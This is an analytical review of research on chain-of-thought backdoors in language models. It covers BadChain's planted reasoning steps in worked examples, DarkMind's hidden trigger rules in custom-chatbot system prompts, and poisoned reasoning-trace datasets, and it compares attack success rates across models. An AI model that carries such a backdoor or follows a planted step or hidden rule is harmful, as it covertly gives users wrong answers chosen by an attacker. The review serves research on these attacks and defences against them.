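# Whether stronger reasoning ability makes language models more vulnerable to chain-of-thought backdoors

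## What a chain-of-thought backdoor is and how vulnerability to it is measured

A chain-of-thought backdoor is a hidden manipulation of a large language model that makes it follow a reasoning step chosen by an attacker whenever a certain signal appears. Otherwise, the model behaves as usual. Researchers disagree about how this danger changes as models get better at reasoning. Some experiments suggest that more capable models follow the attacker's step more reliably, while in others, models that reason at length often discard the step and answer correctly.

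The chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Earlier models needed a prompt to produce one, either a few worked examples or a request for step-by-step reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these from newer systems, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out their reasoning without being asked. The newer systems are called long-reasoning models. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) defines them as models that learned to write long chains of thought either through reinforcement learning or from the output of another model trained that way. The whole chain of thought for one problem is its reasoning trace, which can run to thousands of tokens (words or word fragments)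 and include checks, dead ends and fresh starts.

Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, describe a backdoor as a hidden mechanism that an adversary deliberately implants to produce a chosen behaviour whenever the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger may be a word or phrase, a particular problem regardless of how the user words it, or a condition that arises while the model is working.

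Suppose a problem asks how much a shop earns by selling 12 boxes of 5 pens at 2 dollars a pen. Without the trigger, a model works out that there are 60 pens and that they bring in 120 dollars. With the trigger, it does the same, then adds a planted step that multiplies the result by 2.1, which nothing in the problem justifies, and answers 252. The factor comes from *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), whose own example inflates a forecast of economic output. The attack relies on the model's competence, because the model has to solve the problem before it can give the attacker's answer. The planted step is also visible in the trace, where the model might detect it.

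### Where a planted step can enter

One way to plant a backdoor is through the worked examples in a prompt. If some of them contain both the trigger and the planted step, the model can learn to repeat that step when a new question contains the trigger. The attacker must be someone who writes or handles the prompt. Xiang and colleagues consider a dishonest prompt-writing service or someone who intercepts messages between the user and the chatbot. Either one must also get the trigger into the user's question, which is a demanding requirement.

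An attacker can avoid that difficulty by using the system prompt, the standing instructions that the builder of a customised chatbot writes and that users normally do not see. *DarkMind* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies a malicious builder who hides a rule there and publishes the chatbot on a platform such as OpenAI's GPT Store, which the paper says hosts more than three million customised chatbots. The builder never alters a user's question. The rule can be triggered by something in the model's own reasoning, such as a certain arithmetic operation.

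The third route is through training data, and it is open to anyone who can upload a file. Developers commonly fine-tune models on public collections of reasoning traces. *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) lists several, the most popular with about 76,000 downloads a month. The attacker controls the dataset, or a finished model offered for download, but not how people use the model afterwards. The attacker doesn't have to change the parts of the data that a checker would look at first. Foerster and colleagues, for example, alter only the reasoning trace and leave the question and final answer unchanged.

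Finally, someone can insert a bad step directly into the model's trace while it is reasoning. In their experiments, von Recum and colleagues cut off a correct trace at a chosen point, alter or replace the latest step, and let the same model continue. Outside the laboratory, a faulty result from a software tool or malicious text could have a similar effect.

Only attacks through training data produce a backdoor in the strict sense, one that is stored in the model's weights (the numerical values set by training) and stays with the model wherever it is used. Attacks through worked examples or a system prompt also have a trigger, and the model behaves normally without it, but the backdoor disappears when the prompt is removed. Chaudhari and colleagues call these test-time backdoors. Editing a reasoning trace does not create a backdoor, because there is no trigger and no dormant behavior. The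 field uses the term more loosely, however. *Rethinking Reasoning*, an October 2025 survey by Hu, Wu and colleagues, also classifies errors injected during reasoning as backdoors. The trace-editing experiments are still relevant because they isolate how a model responds to a bad step already in its reasoning.

### The two claims

Xiang and colleagues argued that models with stronger reasoning "exhibit higher susceptibility" to their attack. GPT-4, the best reasoner of the four models they tested, followed the planted step most often. They had reason to expect this, because the attack works only if a model can extract a pattern from a handful of examples and let it override its usual way of solving the problem. They cited earlier research in which larger models could use examples to override what they had previously learned, while smaller ones tended to copy only the examples' format.

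Hu and colleagues make the claim more generally, writing that strengthening language models' reasoning may make them more susceptible. They call it paradoxical that better performance should go with greater vulnerability. Their survey adds less support than it seems to, because it reports no new experiments and spells out the claim only for models that learn from examples in the prompt, with BadChain as the main example. Guo and colleagues also start from the claim, citing Xiang and colleagues, but they then tested newer models, including o1.

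Foerster and colleagues reached the opposite view. They poisoned reasoning traces in training data and found that the model would often write out the planted diversion and still give the right answer. They call this an emergent robustness to backdoors and offer two explanations. One is self-correction, in which the model notices a faulty step in its own trace and abandons it. The other is that the model writes its trace and its answer in separately marked blocks, and a habit learned in the trace often failed to carry over into the answer. Only self-correction gives a reason to expect that better reasoners will be safer. The experiments also did not compare weaker reasoners with stronger ones, since all the poisoned models came from one base model with 32 billion parameters.

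The claims do not directly contradict each other, because they concern different entry points (prompts and training data) and different generations of model. Poisoned training data may also be dangerous for strong models, since Chaudhari and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Foerster's, later found a training-data attack that worked better on larger models.

### What the success rates count

Studies of these backdoors mainly report the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears, but they define that behaviour differently. Xiang and colleagues look for the planted step and the kind of answer it leads to, whether or not the model got the underlying sum right. Foerster and colleagues count traces and answers separately. At their highest level of poisoning, 64% of traces ended on the wrong problem but only 14% of answers did. For Chaudhari and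 colleagues, a success may be a response that recommends a certain product, which involves no calculation. Equal success rates in two studies may therefore measure very different things.

The target-answer rate is stricter. It is the share of triggered inputs on which the final answer is exactly the one the attacker wanted, which is 252 in the shop example. If a model miscounts, arrives at 110 dollars, multiplies by 2.1 and answers 231, the attack has worked, but the answer does not count toward the target-answer rate. As Xiang and colleagues point out, this measure therefore depends on the model's ability as well as on the attack. The effect can be large. In one of their tests on competition mathematics, Llama 2 had an attack success rate of 82% and a target-answer rate of 5%.

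The target-answer rate can also overstate an attack's success. On yes-or-no questions, the attacker's target is the wrong answer, so every ordinary mistake counts as a success. When Xiang and colleagues ran a comparison attack that planted no reasoning step, GPT-4 gave the target answer to 25.3% of these questions, even though the attack success rate was zero. Ordinary error explains practically all of that figure, since GPT-4 answered only 74.5% of untriggered questions correctly.

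That 74.5% is a clean accuracy, the share of untriggered problems that a model answers correctly. Attackers want it to stay high because a drop would expose the attack. Clean accuracy also measures reasoning ability, but for that purpose it should be measured without an attack, because a poisoned prompt can itself lower accuracy.

None of these metrics detects every attack. Hu and colleagues mention a backdoor that makes a model reason at wasteful length and then answer correctly. Even when this attack works as intended, clean accuracy stays high and the usual attack success rate stays near zero.

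Studies that edit traces report recovery instead, meaning that the model reaches the correct answer despite an inserted faulty step. A model can recover by correcting the error or by ignoring its trace when it writes the answer. To measure recovery, von Recum and colleagues sampled eight continuations from each altered trace and counted the problem as a success if at least five were right. They used only problems that every model in the study had already solved, so that a failure would reflect the insertion rather than the problem's difficulty.

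### Ability, size and thinking length

"Stronger model" can mean a model that solves more problems (reasoning ability), has more parameters (model size), or writes longer traces (thinking length). These tend to rise together, but not always. When von Recum and colleagues asked models to find the first mistake in a faulty chain of reasoning, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning-plus beat the 70-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Llama-70B on all five tasks. When they inserted unrelated encyclopaedia text into the traces, their smallest model's traces grew by 665%, the most of any model, yet it was the worst at recovering.

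Some experiments vary one quantity at a time. Chaudhari and colleagues tested several thinking budgets and, separately, several model sizes within one family. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026), which studies attacks through a form of reinforcement learning that rewards automatically checkable answers, breaks down attack success by trace length. Xiang and colleagues instead compared four models from three companies. These models differed in training as well as ability, so "stronger" in their claim can only mean higher clean accuracy.

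### Uptake, correction and execution

A simple formula, which none of these studies uses, helps to show how ability could work in both directions:

success = r × (1 − c) × e

Here r is the chance that the model adopts the planted step, c is the chance that it then corrects it, and e is the chance that it does the rest without error, including the ordinary work of solving the problem. The attack succeeds only if the model gives exactly the attacker's answer, so the product corresponds to the target-answer rate. The numbers below are invented.

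| Model | r (uptake) | c (correction) | e (execution) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Strong, rarely corrects | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Strong, usually corrects | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.19 |

The weak model's errors partly protect it, because it misses the pattern in some cases and gets the sum wrong in others. A strong model that rarely corrects itself loses that protection, and the attack's success rate more than doubles. If the same strong model discards four in five planted steps, it is safer than the weak one. Greater ability can therefore raise or lower vulnerability, depending on which of the three factors it changes most.

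Neither of the two experimental designs yields all three numbers in the formula. The attack success rate of Xiang and colleagues roughly tracks r × (1 − c), and the difference between it and the target-answer rate reflects e. Von Recum and colleagues write the bad step into the trace themselves, which fixes uptake at the outset, so they mostly measure correction.

This formula is crude. Over a long trace, a language model has many chances to drop a planted step and to pick it up again, and c must depend on what the step looks like. The model may be more likely to correct an arithmetic slip than to reject a rule from the system prompt, since following the system prompt is usually the right thing to do. The formula also leaves out cases where an ordinary mistake happens to produce the target answer.

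Whatever values are used, uptake and execution cannot exceed 1. Once a model is close to 1 on both, further gains in ability can hardly make the attack more successful, and any large change must come from correction. In the example, the strong model would need to correct about 57% of planted steps to match the weak model's 0.40.

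## BadChain: planted steps in example solutions, from Llama 2 to GPT-4o

The idea that better reasoners are easier to attack goes back to BadChain, the attack through worked examples described above. Xiang and colleagues presented it in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Each prompt contains four to eight worked examples, followed by the user's question. In the poisoned examples, the planted step follows the correct reasoning and leads to the attacker's answer. The other examples usually stay clean so that the model can learn to leave the step out when there is no trigger.

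The experiments used six benchmarks. GSM8K and ASDiv consist of school-level word problems. MATH consists of competition problems, and Xiang and colleagues used its easier algebra questions. On all three, the attacker's target is the correct answer multiplied by 2.1. CSQA tests common sense with multiple-choice questions, and the target is the option after the correct one. StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions, and the target is the wrong answer. In Letter, the model joins the last letters of four words, and the target is the correct string backwards.

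The four models were Meta's Llama 2 (the 70-billion-parameter version), Google's PaLM 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each was tested with two kinds of trigger, a meaningless string of characters and a rare phrase, under two prompting strategies. In the standard strategy, the model solves each problem once. In self-consistency, it solves each problem ten times and the most common answer counts. Averaged over all these conditions, attack success was 76.6% for Llama 2, 85.1% for GPT-3.5, 87.1% for PaLM 2 and 97.0% for GPT-4. GPT-4 also had the highest average accuracy without an attack, 88.4%.

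GPT-4 did this while behaving almost normally on questions without the trigger. With the character trigger and standard prompting, its accuracy on untriggered GSM8K problems was 90.9% under the poisoned prompt and 91.2% under a clean one.

### Why changing the answers is not enough

The planted step was essential. Xiang and colleagues compared BadChain with an older attack that also puts the trigger into the examples and changes their answers, but adds no reasoning step. That attack works on simple tasks such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. On these six benchmarks, its success rate never exceeded 18.3% with any model, and poisoning more of the examples did not help.

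The proposed explanation rests on in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. When the task is to label a text, a large model can learn from a few examples to swap the labels. A mathematics problem is harder to subvert because each step of the solution follows from the one before, and the examples have to compete with that whole sequence. If an attacker changed only the answer in the shop example from the previous section, the model would see sound reasoning that arrives at 120 dollars, followed by the answer 252, and would have to guess where 252 came from.

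BadChain keeps the correct reasoning and adds one operation at the end that could plausibly belong in the solution. The model still has to associate that operation with the trigger and perform it, even though its usual method would have ended one step earlier. More capable models should be better at both, so ability raises uptake in the formula above.

Xiang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 what the trigger phrase meant. In most cases it identified the phrase as a signal to multiply the result by 2.1, described this as a "specific operation to the standard calculation", and added that the phrase would not normally apply. When the examples had changed answers but no planted step, GPT-4 gave the phrase no significant role. It seemed to detect that some of the answers were wrong, but not consistently.

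This fits the proposed mechanism but doesn't prove it. The question pointed GPT-4 to the phrase, and a model's explanation of its own behaviour may not describe the process that produced it. In the most common kind of failure, GPT-4 explained the rule correctly but left the planted step out of its solution, possibly because the extra request made the prompt look different from the examples. In another case, it worked out the attacker's answer, 126%, judged that this could not be right for the problem, and discarded it. This is self-correction by a 2023 model that wrote only short chains of thought, but it is a single case, and the prompt had asked about the trigger.

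Another test suggests that the rule GPT-4 learned was sometimes narrower than its explanation and depended on where the trigger appeared. In the examples, the trigger always came at the end of the question. When Xiang and colleagues moved it to the beginning of the user's question, attack success fell from 97% to 10% on GSM8K and from 96% to 27% on ASDiv. A model that had learned to multiply whenever the trigger appears would have done so in either position. On StrategyQA, CSQA and Letter, however, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time, so GPT-4 seems to have learned a more general rule on those benchmarks.

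The order of the steps also matters, and Xiang and colleagues tried two defences based on this idea. Shuffling the reasoning steps within every example in the prompt cut the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on GSM8K from 97.0% to 37.7%, but it also lowered accuracy with clean examples from 91.2% to 83.6%. Shuffling all the words of the reasoning cut the success rate to 0.4% and lowered accuracy to 53.5%.

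BadChain judged both defences ineffective because of these losses. That seems right for arithmetic, but it is too harsh for the commonsense tasks. Shuffling the words reduced attack success from 99.6% to 5.3% on CSQA and from 99.1% to 0.7% on StrategyQA, while accuracy fell by only about four points on each. GPT-4 evidently doesn't need intelligible worked examples to answer such questions, so a defender can scramble the examples with little loss of accuracy.

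### Testing the trend across four models

The averages support the claim less clearly than they first appear to. The table orders the models by clean accuracy, meaning accuracy without an attack, averaged over the six benchmarks and two strategies.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) | Attack success without Letter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 58 | 77 | 84 |
| PaLM 2 | 66 | 87 | 91 |
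| GPT-3.5 | 76 | 85 | 84 |
| GPT-4 | 88 | 97 | 98 |

GPT-4 ranks first in both accuracy and attack success, and Llama 2 ranks last in both. PaLM 2's accuracy is ten points lower than GPT-3.5's, but it follows the planted step slightly more often. Llama 2's low average attack success is also due in large part to one benchmark, Letter, where its attack success was between 36% and 40%. Without Letter, its average is level with GPT-3.5's. GPT-4 is therefore more susceptible than the rest, but susceptibility doesn't rise steadily with accuracy among the other three. Even if ability had no effect on susceptibility, there would be a one in four chance that the most accurate of four models was also the most susceptible.

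Part of the apparent effect could also arise because a model that solves more problems will give the attacker's exact answer more often. Dividing the target-answer rate by clean accuracy removes most of this advantage and gives roughly the share of solvable problems on which the model gave the attacker's answer. The next table shows this ratio for the character trigger under standard prompting. It omits StrategyQA, where any wrong answer counts as the target.

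| Benchmark | Llama 2 | PaLM 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| ASDiv | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| CSQA | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| Letter | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| MATH | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.66 |

On GSM8K the trend holds fully after the correction, so GPT-4's advantage does not come only from solving more problems correctly. GPT-4 also ranks first on ASDiv and CSQA and ties for first on Letter. MATH is the exception, because PaLM 2 has by far the highest ratio there despite the lowest accuracy of the four models (29.8%).

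The correction is imperfect because a weak model can also get the multiplication by 2.1 wrong. Llama 2's attack success rate on MATH was 82%, so its ratio of 0.15 there can't mean that it ignored the planted step. More probably, it followed the step but made an arithmetic error before or during it. A ratio slightly above 1, like GPT-4's on CSQA, can occur because the two rates come from separate runs and a mistake can happen to produce the target answer.

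Attack success rates on MATH give less support to the idea that stronger reasoning makes models more vulnerable. With the phrase trigger and standard prompting, the attack success rate was 89.1% on Llama 2 and 72.9% on GPT-3.5, although Llama 2 solves fewer of the problems (33.6% against 59.6%). With the phrase trigger, Llama 2 was also more susceptible than both GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on GSM8K, ASDiv and CSQA.

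Comparisons between the models are uncertain partly because they were not all tested with the same trigger phrase. Llama 2 and PaLM 2 each generated their own, while the two GPT models shared phrases from ChatGPT. With the character trigger, which was identical for every model, MATH was the only benchmark where the attack succeeded more often on Llama 2 than on GPT-3.5. Results also varied with the trigger within one model. When Xiang and colleagues tried three other character strings on GPT-4, attack success on GSM8K ranged from 78% to 94%, compared with 97% for the original. Llama 2's figures are also noisier than the others because, to save computing time, they tested it on samples of 100 to 229 questions per benchmark.

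Xiang and colleagues also chose the number of poisoned examples separately for each model and benchmark, and showed that about twenty test questions are enough to make that choice. On GSM8K with the character trigger, they poisoned four of the eight examples for GPT-4 and PaLM 2, six for Llama 2 and all eight for GPT-3.5. A real attacker would tune the attack in the same way, but it means the models did not all face the same attack. If anything, this makes GPT-4's result more striking, because it had the highest success rate with no more poisoned examples than any other model.

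Poisoning more examples does not always strengthen the attack. On CSQA, GPT-4 became harder to attack when four or five of the seven examples carried the planted step. With more than five, attack success recovered, but accuracy on untriggered questions dropped to near zero. Xiang and colleagues traced the dip in attack success to one example in the prompt. The dip disappeared when they used a different set of examples, and it affected only GPT-4.

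At the other extreme, *MirageBackdoor* (2026), which proposes a different attack and uses BadChain for comparison, reports that BadChain almost always failed at a poison ratio of 5%. It succeeded on 0.15% of inputs with Qwen2.5-1.5B and on none with Llama 3.1 8B. Poisoning even one of eight examples would give a ratio of 12.5%, so *MirageBackdoor* presumably used a different form of BadChain, and these figures are weak evidence of how susceptibility varies with ability.

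Self-consistency raises a model's accuracy without changing its weights, so it can test whether better reasoning increases vulnerability within a single model. PaLM 2's clean accuracy on GSM8K, for instance, rose from 59.3% to 78.1%. Xiang and colleagues found that attacks succeeded at least as often with self-consistency in 41 of 48 comparisons, and took this as further evidence that better reasoning makes models more susceptible.

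A simpler explanation is that voting amplifies whatever a model already does most of the time. Suppose a model follows the planted step on 80% of its attempts at a question, each independent of the others. The majority of ten attempts will then follow it about 98% of the time. If the model follows the step on only 40% of attempts, that figure drops to about 27%. Real attempts at the same question resemble one another, so the effect should be smaller, but the results fit this pattern. With the character trigger, PaLM 2's attack success on GSM8K rose from 89.1% to 95.3%, while Llama 2's on Letter fell from 40% to 37%. Most of the cases in which voting lowered attack success involved Llama 2. The fact that voting makes both correct and planted answers more consistent does not show that one causes the other.

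### Larger and smaller versions of Llama

Comparing models of the same family is a better test because they differ less in how they were built. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) ran BadChain on three sizes of Llama 2 and two of Llama 3. Each test used the character trigger, the full benchmarks, and the same number of poisoned examples. The table gives attack success in percent.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | ASDiv | CSQA | StrategyQA | Letter |
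|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 82.5 | 39.0 | 0.9 | 21.9 | 95.0 | 14.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 81.1 | 15.9 | 10.3 | 88.7 | 77.3 | 26.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 94.7 | 45.4 | 33.1 | 12.9 | 57.3 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.4 | 27.0 | 5.0 | 68.6 | 83.8 | 52.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 99.2 | 38.9 | 22.9 | 98.9 | 96.4 | 22.7 |

Li and colleagues concluded that vulnerability rises with size and accuracy, while weaker models are "too naive" for the attack to work well. They relied mainly on GSM8K, where the trend also holds after correcting for clean accuracy. The ratio rises from 0.41 to 0.46 and 0.77 in the Llama 2 family, and from 0.86 to 0.95 in Llama 3. The larger Llama 3 was also more susceptible than the smaller one on every other benchmark except Letter. Llama 2's results on these benchmarks are much less regular, as susceptibility falls with size on StrategyQA and both rises and falls on CSQA and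 Letter.

GSM8K is also the benchmark where Li and colleagues poisoned all eight examples. With that prompt, none of the five models solved more than 4% of the problems that had no trigger. Llama 3 70B solved 0.9%, compared with 88.5% with a clean prompt. The models had no clean example to show that the planted step was optional, so they presumably applied it to everything. The GSM8K trend is therefore good evidence that stronger models copy a demonstrated procedure more faithfully, but very little evidence about whether they respond to a trigger.

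A milder version of the problem affects the results on CSQA and StrategyQA, even though those prompts included some clean examples. Llama 3 70B reached 98.9% attack success on CSQA, but its accuracy on untriggered questions fell from 83.0% to 5.4%. On StrategyQA, that accuracy fell from 80.7% to 25.4%. The smaller Llama 3 model lost far less accuracy on both. On these tasks, the more capable model picked up the planted step more readily but also applied it more often to untriggered questions, which would make the attack easy to notice.

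The ASDiv results support the claim more cleanly, because attack success rose with size in both families and most of the models kept most of their accuracy on untriggered problems. The success rates were low, though, and the larger models again lost more accuracy than the smaller ones.

These figures also raise doubts about how well the original results replicate. Xiang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both attacked Llama 2 70B with the same trigger and the same number of poisoned examples on ASDiv, but Xiang and colleagues measured 83.7% and Li and colleagues 33.1%. On CSQA, they measured 66.4% and 12.9%, respectively. Li and colleagues suggest that their rates were lower because they compressed the 70B models to run them. Whatever the cause, these differences of more than 50 points within one model are much larger than the 20-point gap between Llama 2 and GPT-4 in the original averages.

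### The attack on GPT-4o and Vicuna

*ELBA-Bench* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to GPT-4o and three sizes of Vicuna, an open-weight chat model, and repeated it on GPT-3.5 and several Llama models. It too reported a paradox in which stronger reasoning goes with greater vulnerability. The table lists the models in order of their accuracy on GSM8K and gives accuracy without an attack, followed by attack success, both in percent.

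| Model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K success | ASDiv accuracy | ASDiv success | CSQA accuracy | CSQA success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 22.9 | 48.1 | 47.4 | 6.7 | 63.9 | 14.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 22.9 | 83.2 | 50.2 | 1.0 | 67.2 | 18.9 |
| Vicuna 13B | 26.7 | 66.4 | 56.5 | 1.0 | 54.1 | 60.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 30.5 | 80.2 | 62.2 | 10.1 | 67.2 | 72.1 |
| Vicuna 33B | 35.9 | 63.4 | 61.7 | 54.1 | 68.0 | 21.3 |
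| GPT-3.5 | 57.3 | 79.4 | 82.8 | 55.5 | 66.4 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0 | 99.2 | 82.8 | 65.1 | 80.3 | 28.7 |
| GPT-4o | 72.5 | 80.2 | 87.6 | 88.0 | 47.5 | 63.9 |

The trend roughly holds on GSM8K. The three Vicuna models are weaker and less susceptible than GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, but the two Llama 2 models don't fit. Llama 2 7B has the same accuracy as Vicuna 7B but an attack success rate 35 points higher, so something other than reasoning ability must matter a great deal.

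As in the Llama experiments, every example in the GSM8K prompt carried the planted step. GPT-4o's accuracy on untriggered problems fell from 72.5% to 4.6%, so it was copying its examples and not reacting to a trigger. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the absence of clean examples caused the collapse, which affected nearly every model, though Vicuna 13B lost only about a point. GPT-3.5 also fell to 4.6%, whereas Xiang and colleagues measured 69.0% for it even though they too had poisoned all eight of its examples. It is unclear why the two results differ so much.

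CSQA appears to reverse the trend. GPT-3.5 answers 66.4% of the questions correctly and follows the planted step on 12.3%, while GPT-4o answers 47.5% correctly and follows the planted step on 63.9%. But GPT-4o's accuracy looks suspiciously low, because GPT-4 scored 86.2% on this benchmark in the original study and GPT-4o itself rose to 73.8% once its prompt contained poisoned examples. Poisoned examples are unlikely to improve a model's common sense, so the low figure may reflect the format of its answers or the way the test graded them. If 73.8% is closer to its real ability, GPT-4o becomes the second most accurate model in the table on CSQA and the reversal largely disappears. The results would then show no clear trend, since Vicuna 13B is far more susceptible than both the smaller and the larger Vicuna, and Llama 2 13B is far more susceptible than Llama 2 7B. The samples are also small.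 With 122 questions, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about nine points.

On ASDiv, all but one of the five models with accuracies below 65% were hardly susceptible, the exception being Vicuna 33B, while the three above 80% were all fairly easy to attack. The attack on GPT-4o succeeded on 88.0% of triggered problems and lowered its accuracy on untriggered ones only from 87.6% to 81.8%, as a working backdoor should. Most of the weaker models also kept their accuracy, so they were solving the problems as usual and ignoring the planted step, rather than being confused by the poisoned prompt. GPT-3.5's accuracy on untriggered problems, however, fell from 82.8% to 36.8%.

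In both repeat studies, ASDiv thus gives the original claim its strongest support, although both studies highlighted GSM8K. Learning a rule that applies only when a trigger is present takes some ability, which many small models lacked. This supports the in-context-learning explanation, but only at the lower end of the ability scale. Once a model can reliably learn such a rule, as GPT-4 could in 2023, getting better at learning it can make the model only slightly more vulnerable.

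All the models in these comparisons write a short solution before answering, so they have few chances to go back and question a planted step. Tests of BadChain on long-reasoning models are harder to find outside work on defences, such as *Thought Purity* (2025), whose experiments cover DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. Guo and colleagues did attack o1, but by hiding a rule in the system prompt.

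## DarkMind: hidden rules in the system prompt of GPT-4o and o1

DarkMind hides a rule among the ordinary instructions in a customised chatbot's system prompt. Under this rule, the model must change its answer if its own reasoning contains a certain arithmetic operation, common word or single letter. In the shop example, a rule tied to multiplication would take effect as soon as the model multiplied 12 by 5, even though nothing in the question looks unusual.

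*Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* (2024) introduced hidden rules of this kind slightly before DarkMind. Its triggers were based on the wording, sentence structure or meaning of the user's text. In DarkMind, Guo and colleagues moved the trigger into the model's reasoning.

The DarkMind paper tests GPT-3.5, Llama 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and o1 on the six datasets from the BadChain experiments and two more sets of mathematics problems, SVAMP and the multiple-choice AQuA-RAT. On mathematics, two of the three rules disrupt the calculation, and any wrong answer counts as a successful attack. The third rule multiplies the result by a fixed factor. The other targets are the same as BadChain's: the next option on CSQA, the opposite answer on StrategyQA and the reversed string on Letter.

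### Recognising the trigger and carrying out the attack

The study is informative because it scores trigger recognition and attack success separately. Recognition is measured with an F1 score, which falls when a model misses a trigger or reports one that isn't there. The attack success rate here covers only cases where the trigger has already activated. The table gives both scores in percent and averages the two commonsense datasets (CSQA and StrategyQA).

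| Model | Commonsense recognition | Commonsense success | Letter recognition | Letter success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 88.6 | 26.0 | 81.5 | 15.4 |
| Llama 3 | 53.9 | 30.4 | 84.3 | 19.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.2 | 68.7 | 99.0 | 94.4 |
| GPT-4o | 89.9 | 67.9 | 100.0 | 95.1 |
| o1 | 94.2 | 72.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 |

GPT-3.5 recognised the trigger on commonsense questions almost as well as o1 did, but the attack then succeeded only about a third as often. The gap is even wider on Letter. A single success rate would not show whether GPT-3.5 had missed the trigger or had recognised it without following the hidden rule.

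GPT-3.5's weakness at the original tasks explains only part of the shortfall. It solves 46.4% of Letter problems without an attack, so it could hardly have produced the correct string backwards much more often than that, but the attack succeeded only 15.4% of the time. On CSQA, it answers 65.7% of questions correctly without an attack, and the attack only requires it to shift its answer to the next option. Yet the attack succeeded in only 16.7% of cases. Because the shift is easy, GPT-3.5 more likely noted the trigger and then kept its original answer than tried to shift it and failed.

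On StrategyQA, a model that recognised the trigger but did not act on it would still give wrong answers at its normal rate, which is 25% for GPT-3.5. The attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 was 35.4%. If the target was always the wrong answer, and GPT-3.5 made its usual number of mistakes before reversing any answers, it reversed only about a fifth of them. The same rough calculation gives reversal rates of 77% for GPT-4o and 85% for o1.

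These failures don't fit neatly into the formula in the first section. A model that detects a trigger but doesn't act on it has adopted only part of the planted step, so some apparent execution failures are incomplete uptake. They could even be correction, although nothing in the results suggests that GPT-3.5 deliberately rejected the rule.

Weak models also had trouble recognising complicated triggers. One of the mathematics rules requires the model to find both an operation and a particular number within it. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5's recognition score was 93.5% for the operation alone but 62.5% for this harder trigger, on which o1 scored 98.6%. Llama 3 also recognised the common-word trigger poorly on StrategyQA, at 46.7%.

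Many of the recognition errors were false alarms. For GPT-4o on CSQA, Guo and colleagues counted 13 false alarms and two missed triggers. The rule in this test had the model review its own reasoning steps before deciding whether to act. Such a review is usually a safeguard, but it made this backdoor more precise, since removing it raised the false alarms from 13 to 44.

Stronger models were also less likely to apply the hidden rule to questions without the trigger. Adding the rule lowered o1's accuracy on untriggered Letter problems from 99.8% to 99.5%, but lowered Llama 3's from 69.0% to 31.9%. In some of the BadChain experiments, by contrast, capable models copied the planted step into almost every answer. DarkMind states the trigger condition in words, so a capable model doesn't have to infer it from examples.

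### What long reasoning changed

Comparing GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and o1 shows whether the increase came with general ability or with long reasoning. The next table gives the attack success rate on every dataset, in percent. For mathematics, it uses the rule that multiplies the result, because ordinary mistakes inflate the rates for the other two rules.

| Dataset | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
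| GSM8K | 79.5 | 92.5 | 100 |
| MATH | 56.2 | 78.4 | 95.5 |
| ASDiv | 75.8 | 85.4 | 96.2 |
| SVAMP | 74.8 | 90.4 | 100 |
| AQuA-RAT | 32.5 | 60.1 | 69.4 |
| CSQA | 16.7 | 67.2 | 68.5 |
| StrategyQA | 35.4 | 68.6 | 75.4 |
| Letter | 15.4 | 95.1 | 99.3 |

On the last three datasets, nearly all of the increase comes between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, neither of which uses long reasoning. On Letter, success rises by 80 points from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and by four more with o1. On the mathematics datasets, the increase is split more evenly between the two steps, and on ASDiv the step from GPT-4o to o1 is slightly larger.

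The attack succeeded more often on o1, which reasons at length, than on GPT-4o in all 18 combinations of dataset and rule, counting all three mathematics rules. The average gap was about eight percentage points. Part of this gap comes from o1's higher accuracy. On CSQA, dividing attack success by clean accuracy gives 0.92 for GPT-4o and 0.91 for o1, so o1's slightly higher attack success rate there reflects only that it answers slightly more questions correctly.

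The difference between the two models on any one dataset means little, because Guo and colleagues used only 100 questions per trigger type and ran each test three times. If the repeats used the same questions, a rate near 70% has a margin of error of about nine points, far more than the gap on CSQA. The consistency across datasets and the size of the gap between GPT-3.5 and the stronger models are better evidence.

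For the two disruptive rules, ordinary errors inflate the attack's success rate on weak models. GPT-3.5 gets 58% of AQuA-RAT questions wrong without an attack, so much of the 71.5% success rate with one of these rules comes from ordinary errors. If every question it would have missed anyway counts as a success, the attack caused wrong answers on only about a third of the questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. For o1, where the success rate was 93.7%, the attack did so on about nine in ten. Removing ordinary errors therefore widens the gap between weak and strong models.

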